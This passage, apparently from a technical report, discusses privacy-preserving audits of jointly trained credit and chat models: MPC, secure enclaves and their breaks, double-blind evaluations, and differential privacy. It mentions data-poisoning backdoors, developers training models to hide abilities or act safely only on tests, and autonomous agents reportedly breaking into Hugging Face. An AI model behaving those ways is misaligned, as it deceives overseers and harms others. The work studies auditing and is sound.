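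Lycklama and colleagues argue that checks before deployment can find only known problems, and that some faults become visible only after a long time. Tracing a model's bad behaviour back to its training data can uncover a new kind of poison, even one far too rare to turn up in a sample. But somebody must first notice the bad behaviour, and a backdoor may have no visible effect until the attacker uses it.

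Every prediction has 20 most influential records, even if the model and its data are sound, so a high score isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Without a minimum score, auditors would open some innocent borrowers' records in every audit.

Someone could also misuse tracing to find a particular person's record. If the supervisor fills in a test application with everything it knows about a borrower, that borrower's record may well be among those that most influenced the prediction. The banks could restrict tracing to predictions behind real complaints, or require a second body to approve each request. They could also open records in stages, first naming only the bank that supplied the record and then asking that bank to show the relevant part of its file.

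### What the banks can still keep from one another

MPC is meant to keep the other banks from learning about bank 2's borrowers. Opening records to the supervisor alone preserves this protection, but does little to reassure a bank that distrusts the supervisor.

| How the supervisor gets records | Who or what chooses them | Most it can read | Promise among the banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank shows its file | The bank, or a law | That bank's whole file | Kept |
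| Random sample | A draw after the commitment | The agreed number of records | Kept |
| Match with a list | Whoever writes the list | Matching records, up to any limit | Kept |
| Quorum | The members who hold the key | Every file encrypted with that key | Weaker: depends on the members too |
| Tracing | A score based on one prediction | The highest-scoring records | Kept, if the scores stay hidden |

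In every case, a dishonest supervisor could still tell another bank what it reads. With the quorum, two dishonest members can read everything even without help from the supervisor or any bank, and if one of them represents a bank, that bank can learn the other banks' records.

### The objection from the encryption debate

In 2015, the director of the FBI and the British prime minister were calling for guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, argued that no such system would be safe. A built-in way for officials to read data can also help thieves and corrupt insiders, and other governments will demand the same access.

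The report gives examples from telephone networks. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people listened to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through wiretapping functions built into a telephone switch for lawful use. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

Abelson and colleagues also explain that good security practice aims to leave attackers as little as possible to steal. Modern messaging services discard each encryption key after use, so someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. A permanent key for the police undoes this protection. In MPC training, the computing parties can also delete their shares after the run. But under the quorum arrangement, encrypted copies of all the data remain for as long as an audit might be needed, and anyone who steals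 enough of the key can read them.

This objection is much weaker against the other methods. Each bank has its own file anyway, and a sample or a search needs no master key. A hacker who breaks into bank 2 gets the same records whether or not the supervisor can audit them. But the bank has to keep its file for longer, and the supervisor's copies give hackers another target. The objection about misuse still applies to matching and tracing, because officials could use either to search for individuals.

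Supporters of a quorum can reply that no single person or organisation can open the data. Abelson and colleagues accepted that security engineers would normally split such a valuable key or keep it offline, but considered this impractical for the police, who wanted rapid access. An audit a year after training can usually wait a few weeks, so the members could keep their shares offline and meet to use them. This is a good defence against theft by outsiders, but a weaker one if one government controls both the court and the supervisor, or if all the members use the same flawed software.

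Logging gives only limited protection. In Greece, the telephone company hadn't bought the wiretapping option, so it lacked the auditing features that came with it, and the spying was discovered only after some text messages went astray. A proper log might have exposed the spying sooner, but couldn't have undone the harm. When samples and searches run as joint computations, the banks take part in every opening and can keep their own records of it. But a quorum whose members have the key and the encrypted files can decrypt them privately, without leaving an entry in any log.

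Limits on scope work best when the banks build them into the system. If the law says that the supervisor may use the data only to audit credit models, a later government can change the law and use the same key for tax investigations. It would be harder for that government to raise a limit of 4,000 records in a joint computation, because the computing parties would have to run different software. When a quorum holds the keys, using separate keys limits the damage from any one theft. The members can also destroy their shares after an agreed period, though nobody can prove that a member kept no copy.

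The report also concedes that companies already store spare keys to their own encrypted laptops, and that this works tolerably well in a regulated industry within one country. Three banks with the same supervisor are close to that case. If the banks are in three countries, they must decide whose court belongs to the quorum and what happens when another country demands access. A quorum is hard to justify in that situation unless the banks can't rely on one another to keep their files. Even then, a contract with heavy penalties for a missing file may deter most cheating without creating another copy of everyone's data.

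## Audits inside protected hardware

MPC is defined by comparison with a trusted person who collects the files, trains the model and hands out only the agreed results. Much of this role can be filled by a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator can't read. The enclave can also show outsiders which code it ran. Data inside it is in ordinary readable form, so the computation runs at nearly normal speed.

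### How an enclave works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave relies on secret numbers the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave keeps in memory. The machine's owner can copy the memory but can't read it, and the encryption key disappears when the enclave stops.

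The signing key makes *attestation* possible. As the software loads, the chip hashes each layer of it, from the firmware up to the application, and signs the hashes. The three banks and their supervisor could use this as follows:

1. They agree on a program that trains the model and computes the audit function, and each of them works out what its hash should be.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the program.
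3. Each party sends the enclave a fresh random number. It gets back a signed report that contains this number, the hashes and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
4. If the signature and the hashes are right, the party encrypts its file so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it.
5. The program trains the model, sends it to bank 1, sends the audit result to the supervisor and shuts down.

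Attestation shows which program ran, but not that the program is safe. A program that sent all three files to bank 1 could still get a valid report. The parties must therefore read the source code and be able to rebuild the program from it and get the same hash.

Trask and colleagues also let a party hide parts of its code from the others. The hidden code can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A supervisor could use this to hide its question from the banks, which Arc doesn't allow. But the result still leaves the enclave, and hidden audit code could encode a borrower's record in it, so the banks would have to limit the result's size.

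### Trusting the chip instead of one another

With MPC, bank 2 can run one of the computing machines itself, and its file stays secret unless too many of the parties collude. With an enclave, bank 2 sends its whole file to a single machine. Trask and colleagues consider this safe if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against their customers. That assumes nobody else can break the chip, but researchers have broken such chips several times since 2025.

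Two of the 2025 attacks, *TEE.fail* and Battering RAM, use a small device inserted between a server's memory and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the same weakness, which is that current server chips encrypt the same data at the same address identically until the key changes. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and infers secrets from repeated values, while Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same piece of memory. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail is cheap, takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but the attacker must also take control of the operating system.

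*πCreds* (2026) notes that chip makers don't promise to stop attackers with physical access to the machine, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem. *TEE Anchor* says that, as of 2026, it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Some attacks need no device. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites one on Intel's enclaves that steps through a program one instruction at a time and tracks the program's use of the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server chips that extracts the secret from which their signing keys are derived.

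For an audit, a stolen signing key can do more damage than a data leak. Whoever has it can train a model on any data, on an ordinary computer, and give the supervisor a report with a valid signature saying that the agreed program did the work in an enclave. The banks have a reason to do this, so none of them should host the machine. The attacks with a device require someone to install it on the server, so a cloud company with guarded buildings and no stake in the audit would be a better host. But everyone would then have to trust that company's staff, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

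### Testing a model without seeing it

Most enclave audits so far have examined models, not their training data. The argument for them is that evaluators want to keep their test questions secret and companies don't want to hand over their weights. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's ordinary interface reveals them to the company, which may then train on them, by accident or on purpose. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely only on the test.

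Secrecy on both sides makes it hard for a company to dispute a test, because the company has never seen it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in an audit, which might require the evaluator to reveal some of the questions afterwards.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a protocol for a company and an auditor who don't trust each other (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The company loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads an encrypted test and the code that runs it. The enclave publishes a single overall result in a public log, with an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. When customers later use the model in another enclave, each answer comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it. Customers who check these attestations would notice if the company deployed a different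 model from the one that passed the audit.

The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon's enclaves, which ran the model on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors (GPUs), so they had to compress it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test and processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 58.9% and 202 tokens per second for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

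Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

They also point out that users must trust the hardware vendor, and that enclaves with GPUs were limited to one GPU at the time. Nvidia has since removed that limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. The need to trust the vendor is harder to remove. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to fake a result but easier to steal the secrets, because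 a thief needs to break only one of the enclaves.

### The OpenMined trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has taken part in several trials of external audits. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the first two trials in the table.

| Company and year | Evaluators | What they ran | Hidden from the evaluators | Hidden from the company |
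|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, 2023 | outside researchers | an analysis of which videos its algorithm recommended | the data | nothing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | GPT-2 on five rows of biology questions | the weights | the questions |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | AVERI, an AI auditing institute; Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts | the weights and some of the code | the prompts and answers |

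The Dailymotion trial used a secure server instead of an enclave. The researchers wrote their code using invented sample data, and the company reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The 2024 trial was a rehearsal, since the model and the questions were public. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, and that transferring the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. People spent most of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code.

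The 2026 trial was the first with real secrets on both sides, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, covering hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

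*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that the evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. They couldn't fully inspect the proprietary code that Gemini depends on, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact version of the operating system that ran in the enclave. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation, and the machine was in Google's cloud. The trial therefore protected the prompts well against an accidental leak, but less well against a company determined to read them.

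Enclaves also don't give an auditor the right to ask questions. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's trials up to that point, the system's owner could refuse any question. They suggest that legislation could compel companies to accept important research. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

### How much access auditors need

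Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's weights and internal activity, information about its training, records of computing use, and staff. They recommend secure environments for the most sensitive material and count proprietary training data as sensitive.

One proposed framework has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, and an audit costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the next, they gather evidence themselves over several months, for around $1 million or more. At the highest, they could detect even fairly small hidden training runs, partly through hardware attestation, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Enclaves alone wouldn't make them feasible, because an enclave attests only to what happens inside it and a company could train another model elsewhere.

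The access an auditor needs also depends on what they are checking. Seeing a model's internals wasn't the main need in the fairness audits that Goyal and colleagues simulated, but it was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answers. To detect lies by large language models, the auditor needed access to one hidden layer (a stage of the model's internal processing), and further layers added little. More access didn't always help with kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on.

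An enclave could help with both tasks. It can let the auditor's code read hidden layers without giving the auditor the weights, and attestation can show that the answers came from the model.

Goyal and colleagues also describe an investigation with very limited access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. An enclave might make a company more willing to grant wider access, but the company could still refuse.

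### Attesting what a model was trained on

None of these trials checked a model's training data. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that can. It uses an enclave to run operations such as cleaning a dataset, computing a statistic or fine-tuning a model, and signs a report for each with hashes of its inputs and outputs.

An auditor can connect these reports without seeing any records. If one report shows that 8% of the borrowers in a dataset are under 25, and another shows that a model was fine-tuned on a dataset with the same hash, the auditor knows that the 8% figure applies to the model's fine-tuning data.

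Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on disk, where the machine's owner could alter a record between the check and the training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the training program reads it, and multiplies the hashes together. If three records have the hashes 20, 30 and 7, their product modulo 101 is 59, in whatever order the program reads them. If someone alters the last record and its hash becomes 8, the product becomes 53. Each hash also covers the record's position in the file, so the owner can't secretly substitute one record for another.

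Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples with one GPU in less than four and a half hours. PAL\*M's checks took at most 1.4% of that time. The checks can take a larger share when the operation is simple. They increased the time needed to compute a statistic over 74 million records from 5.5 hours to 9.6 when the data stayed on disk, but added almost no time when the data fitted in protected memory. These comparisons leave out the slowdown from the enclave itself, which Trask and colleagues put at less than 5%.

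The cryptographic schemes are much slower than protected hardware. VeilTune took 2.5 hours to process 4,800 short sentences, with a model less than a twentieth as large. A full proof of training for even a small image classifier would take years.

But PAL\*M's security analysis excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that let an attacker infer secrets). A forged attestation would defeat the system. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave training across many machines to future work, so the system isn't ready for pretraining a frontier model. Like a commitment, PAL\*M's reports can't show that the borrowers in a file exist.

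### What the banks would gain and lose

The three banks could train their credit model in an enclave today, and probably a chatbot as well. They could use ordinary training software and would avoid the errors that force VeilTune to cancel some of its steps. If the agreed program included a search tool, the supervisor could investigate anything odd, and even read individual records, before the enclave shut down. That would fit the AI Act's provision for remote access better than a system that returns only totals.

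An enclave also helps protect against collusion among all three banks. In Arc, they could sign a false receipt if they controlled every computing party. In an enclave, the chip signs the report, so they would have to break the chip or steal its key to forge it.

A supervisor who arrives a year later would have the same problem as with Arc. The enclave's encryption key is gone, so the banks must supply their files again for a new enclave to check against the hashes in the old report. The supervisor may also doubt the report itself, because anyone who has since extracted the chip's signing key could have forged a report about a training run that never took place. The banks should therefore publish the report immediately after training, as *Attestable Audits* does, so the supervisor can see that it existed before anyone was known to have broken that type of chip.

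The main disadvantage compared with MPC is that all three files are readable in one place. An attacker who breaks the enclave during training gets everything, whereas one who breaks into a single computing party in MPC gets only shares. The banks can also choose who runs the computing parties but not who designed the chip, and every chip of the same type may have the same flaw.

The banks could combine MPC with enclaves by running each computing party in an enclave from a different manufacturer. An attacker who broke one manufacturer's chip would then see only one party's shares. Attestation would show that every party had run the agreed software, so the banks could use the faster protocols for semi-honest parties, although a forged attestation would remove that assurance. Training would still be as slow as any other MPC run. That is acceptable for a small credit model, but a chatbot the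 size of Llama-3.1-8B would still have to train in a single enclave, with all three banks' files inside.

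## How much the answers to audits give away

Suppose the three banks let their supervisor count records in the combined files but not ask about individuals. The supervisor asks how many borrowers have been bankrupt, and the answer is 57. It then asks for the same count excluding 43-year-old dentists from a certain small town, and the answer is 56. If only one borrower fits that description, the supervisor now knows that borrower has been bankrupt.

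Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes this attack on a medical database and explains that encrypting the records wouldn't help, because the leak comes from the database working correctly. MPC wouldn't help either, since the banks agreed to reveal both counts.

### Refusing dangerous questions

The banks could have software compare each new question with the earlier answers and refuse any that would expose someone, but a refusal can also reveal information. *Query Auditing*, by Shmatikov, illustrates this with an example from Nissim, adapted here to late payments. The supervisor asks how many late payments three borrowers made in total, and the answer is 15. It then asks for the highest number that any of them made, and the software refuses. A highest number of 7 would be safe to disclose, because the supervisor couldn't tell which borrower it belonged to. The software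 would refuse only if the highest number were 5, so the supervisor can infer from the refusal that each borrower made exactly five late payments.

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called *simulatable auditing*, where "auditing" means checking the questions. The software decides whether to refuse a new question from that question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the data. The supervisor could have predicted the refusal, so it learns nothing from being refused.

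This makes the software very cautious. After giving a total of 15, it must refuse to give the highest number, because all three numbers could be 5. A strict version would even refuse every count of defaulters, because if the supervisor asks how many of 200 borrowers defaulted, the answer could be 200, which would expose them all.

Dangerous combinations of answers are also hard to recognise. Suppose the answers show that exactly one of borrowers A, B and C defaulted, exactly one of B and D, and exactly one of A and D. No two of these answers expose anyone, but all three show that C and D defaulted. Dwork and Roth (2014) warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that checking for such combinations can take too much computation. If the supervisor can phrase questions freely enough, there may be no algorithm that can always tell whether two questions form an attack like the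 one on the dentist.

### Rebuilding a file from approximate counts

The banks could instead make every answer slightly wrong. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that small errors don't protect a file from someone who asks enough questions.

Dwork gives a short version of the proof. Suppose there are 10,000 borrowers, the secret is who defaulted, and every answer is off by at most 25. An attacker asks for the number of defaulters in every possible group of borrowers. The attacker then tries possible lists of defaulters until one matches every answer to within 25. The true list would pass this test, so the search always succeeds.

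The list the attacker finds must be close to the true one, though it may not match exactly. Among the borrowers who never defaulted, the true count of defaulters is 0, so the answer for that group was at most 25. The count from the attacker's list must be within 25 of that answer, so the list wrongly marks at most 50 of these borrowers as defaulters. By the same argument, it misses at most 50 real defaulters. The list is therefore right about at least 9,900 of the 10,000 borrowers. In general, if the answers are off by at most *E*, the attacker gets at most 4*E* borrowers wrong.

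Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ groups, but more practical attacks need far fewer questions. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of borrowers, which is 100 here, the attacker can ask random questions, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of borrowers. This works even if more than a fifth of the answers are completely wrong. Dwork and Roth sum up the result as a law: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". This law applies to every method of protecting data. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* credits these attacks with leading directly to the definition of differential privacy.

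An audit may involve only fifty questions about 10,000 borrowers, which is far too few for this kind of reconstruction. Dwork reports that when there are far fewer counts than records, errors smaller than the square root of the number of records can be enough to protect everyone. The answers still need some error, because the supervisor was able to expose the dentist with two exact counts.

### Copying an adapter from extra outputs

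The attack by Xie and colleagues on three earlier fine-tuning protocols shows how much a few extra outputs can reveal. The secret was the model owner's adapter, not the training data. In SAP, the data owner sees intermediate results called hidden representations, which are the lists of numbers that pass between the model's layers. In PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning, the data owner sees only the scores from which the model chooses its answer.

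The data owner starts with an adapter of the same shape as the real one and adjusts it until it produces the same intermediate results for the same inputs. The researchers let the data owner use the results of a single training step on 32 samples, then measured how often the copy and the real adapter agreed on the sentiment of new film reviews. For comparison, they tested a model that the data owner had trained alone on its own examples.

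| Protocol | What the data owner saw | Agreement of a model trained alone | Agreement of the copy | With 512 extra public sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | hidden representations | 90.6% | 99.2% | – |
| PrivTuner | scores | 90.6% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| SecP-Tuning | scores | 88.1% | 91.0% | 94.3% |

The 99.2% agreement is less striking given that a review is either positive or negative, and a model trained alone already agreed with the adapter 90.6% of the time. Still, the copy cut the disagreements from 9.4% to 0.8%. On the hardest of the four tasks, agreement rose from 72.4% to 93.0%. SAP, which leaked the most, splits the model between the parties instead of using MPC. SecP-Tuning, which uses MPC, leaked the least because its scores came from slightly altered versions of the adapter.

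Showing the intermediate results less often wouldn't have helped much. When the attacker used 100 training steps instead of one, agreement rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The attack did not invalidate the protocols' security proofs, and an audit could leak information in the same way. If the banks let their protocol reveal an additional answer, someone must separately work out what the recipient could calculate from it. For example, a supervisor who collects detailed explanations of many test decisions might be able to build a copy of bank 1's model.

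### A budget for answers

The banks can apply differential privacy to audit answers as well as to training. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of the data that differ in one record, and let *K* be a procedure that uses some randomness to compute the answer. *K* is ε-differentially private if

$$\Pr[K(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D')\in S]$$

for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers. With ε = 1, adding or removing a borrower can make any answer at most 2.7 times as likely.

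Because one borrower can change a count by at most 1, the computing parties can protect the count by adding random Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the noise averages 2 in either direction. The supervisor might then receive 59 and 55, or 56 and 58, instead of 57 and 56, and couldn't tell whether the dentist had been bankrupt. The parties must draw the noise jointly inside MPC, since anyone who knew it could subtract it.

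Differential privacy limits only the extra risk that borrowers take by having their own records included. People can still learn things about a borrower in other ways. Dwork imagines someone who knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives the average height of Lithuanian women would reveal Turing's height to that person, even though he isn't in the database.

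If the supervisor could repeat a question without limit, it could average out the noise. The banks therefore set a total budget, and each answer uses up some of it. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 5, which allows a factor of about 148. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath explain in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) that this simple sum is the best possible guarantee under the definition above. If the banks also allow a small extra term, δ, on the right-hand side of the inequality, the total for many answers with small ε grows more slowly. A hundred answers at ε = 0.05 also sum to 5, but with δ at one in a million, an older formula lowers the total to about 2.9. Kairouz and colleagues prove an even tighter limit.

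The information revealed by answers to different recipients also adds up if the recipients share them. If supervisors in three countries each have a budget of 1, together they could learn as much as one supervisor with a budget of 3. The trained model can reveal information too. If the banks trained it without differential privacy, there is no overall limit on what it and the audit reveal together, although the audit's own contribution remains limited.

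Some useful questions use very little of the privacy budget. For example, the supervisor may want to know how many borrowers are in each of ten age groups. Each borrower belongs to only one group, so the whole table uses no more of the budget than a single count. With ε = 0.1, each number would be off by about 10, which hardly matters in a file of 40,000 borrowers. Checking whether the data is representative, as the AI Act requires, therefore works well under differential privacy.

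The noise protects the banks' own secrets less. Bank 2's default rate depends on thousands of records, so the noise barely changes it, and a rival could learn a lot from it.

### What the noise hides from the auditor

Noise added to an audit's answers to protect an innocent borrower also makes a bad record harder to detect. Suppose an auditor raises an alarm whenever an answer looks suspicious, and 1% of clean files trigger one. Kairouz and colleagues show that, under differential privacy, the chance that any such test raises an alarm for a file with one bad record is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1, that is at most 2.7%, little better than the 1% the auditor would get by raising alarms at random.

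For *k* bad records and a false-alarm rate α, the limit becomes

$$\Pr[\text{alarm}]\;\le\;\min\bigl(e^{k\varepsilon}\alpha,\;\;1-e^{-k\varepsilon}(1-\alpha)\bigr).$$

The table shows the highest possible chance of detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Here ε covers all the answers the auditor uses.

| Bad records | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
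| 250 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 12% |

With ε = 1, an auditor can therefore easily detect the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, provided the auditor has a question that picks them out. With ε = 0.01, the noise on a count has an average size of 100. To keep false alarms at 1%, the auditor must set the alarm threshold at a noisy count of 391. A file with 250 bad records would exceed that threshold only 12% of the time.

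A compromise is possible for attacks of this size. With ε = 0.025, the same test detects 250 bad records 95% of the time, and a total privacy budget of 1 allows 40 such searches. But nothing similar works for one stolen document or one illegal image, because the auditor would need to detect the presence of a single record, which is what differential privacy hides.

Researchers have known about this conflict for years. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and reports the number of unusual records instead of identifying them. *DPOAD* (2022) argues that analysts who need to know whether particular records exist must accept a weaker definition of privacy. Showing the supervisor a random sample of real records also violates the standard definition. The supervisor has some chance of seeing a borrower's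 record if it is in the file and no chance if it isn't, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero.

Another option is to protect only the innocent. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) considers an agency that searches a social network for terrorists or infected people. The agency starts with a known target and looks for others closely connected to the targets it has found. Checking whether someone is a target takes substantial resources. The agency adds noise when it chooses whom to check next, so the published list of targets reveals little about anyone else's contacts. In experiments on two large social networks, this method found almost as many targets as a search without noise.

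The banks could apply this idea by opening records that meet an agreed definition of "bad" and giving all other borrowers differential privacy. But Kearns and colleagues assume that a check reliably identifies targets. If the banks' definition is wrong, an innocent borrower loses protection. The agency in Kearns and colleagues' setting can also see the whole network, so the noise protects people from those who see only the results, not from the agency. The banks would have to run the search under MPC to hide the data from the supervisor as well.

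### When the auditor doesn't know what to ask

A count is useful only if the auditor knows what to count. Auditors who want open-ended access point out that they often start with only a suspicion. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, for instance, questioning the models worked only for auditors who already knew which politician to ask about. An auditor who reads the training conversations may notice the politician's name without looking for it.

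Agreeing on questions in advance also makes it hard to follow up on a discovery. The inquiry into the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, the only external one according to Goyal and colleagues, had seven agreed questions. An eighth that came up on the third day would not have been covered.

Supporters of restricted access have three main replies. One is that the supervisor can ask questions in stages. Suppose it begins with a table of refusal rates by district and sees that one district stands out. It then asks for that district's figures by bank, and finally for the suspicious bank's figures by month of entry. With ε = 0.1 for each of the three tables, the total ε is 0.3, and the supervisor has narrowed the problem to one bank's records from one month.

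Differential privacy allows this because the budget used adds up the same way even if each question depends on earlier answers. The banks can therefore agree on a total budget and the types of question the supervisor may ask, rather than approve a list of questions before training. If they don't know how many questions there will be, Dwork suggests using half of the remaining budget each time. The budget never runs out, but the noise doubles with every answer. With a total budget of 1, the noise in the tenth count would average about 1,000.

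Staged questions work only for problems that show up in the statistics. A few hundred conversations with an odd trigger phrase won't affect the refusal rate in any district, and the supervisor might never think to count them.

The second reply is that auditors can write their own code, which the data owner reviews before it runs, as in the Dailymotion trial. Beers and Toner report that the researchers chose their topic after the company had loaded its data, and that the company didn't need an extensive legal review. So a willing company can approve a question it didn't plan for. But the researchers had a precise question about how the algorithm treated suggestive videos, so the trial provides little evidence about investigators who don't yet know what is wrong.

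Code review also reveals the auditor's suspicions to the company. The auditor can hide part of the code, as Trask and colleagues allow, but then the company can't check it as closely. A reviewer who sees all the code may still miss two harmless-looking programs whose results together expose a borrower. A privacy budget is more reliable because it limits what the results reveal even when the reviewer misses such a combination.

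The third reply is to give the auditor synthetic records that resemble the real ones. Dwork describes a method that approximately preserves the share of records with each of many properties while satisfying differential privacy. The method needs a large enough dataset, and in some cases no efficient algorithm can achieve this. Synthetic records can show an auditor how the files are organised and help with writing code, as invented data did in the Dailymotion trial.

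Synthetic datasets are much less useful for finding rare faults. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned (0.025%), a synthetic dataset whose proportions are accurate only to within 0.1 percentage points could leave them out. The auditor also can't check individual synthetic records for labelling mistakes, because those records don't correspond to real borrowers.

Staged questions are probably the best of these replies when the problem affects many people, as with discrimination against one district. None of the replies can replace reading real records when the problem is an unknown backdoor. Even then, the supervisor may be able to use a few rounds of questions to choose which records to open, instead of reading whole files.

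### Who approves the questions

Identifiable abort identifies a party that breaks the protocol, but a guilty bank can vote to veto a question without breaking it. Lycklama and colleagues restrict questions to prevent leaks, but any restriction gives whoever sets it power over what can be asked.

A bank can also obstruct an audit without openly refusing it. It could argue for ε = 0.01 to protect its customers' privacy, knowing that an auditor would then have at most a 12% chance of detecting its 250 poisoned records. If the bank's customers can request audits, it could encourage them to ask enough harmless questions to use up the privacy budget before the supervisor asks any. The banks should therefore reserve part of the budget for the supervisor. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, which is a good reason to let a public body make it.

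Someone independent should also approve the questions. Beers and Toner point to a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted, so the companies wouldn't decide which research goes ahead. For the banks, a court or a data protection authority could vet the questions, which would also stop the supervisor from using them to look for a particular person.

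Whoever decides whether to refuse a question should follow the same rule as the software in simulatable auditing, and consider only the question and the earlier answers. A bank can't be trusted to do this, because it can run the supervisor's question on its own file first and object only if it dislikes the result. The banks could still object to the independent body, for example because a question would use too much of the budget. But that body should decide without seeing the data, so that its refusals reveal nothing about the data and an embarrassing answer can't influence the decision.
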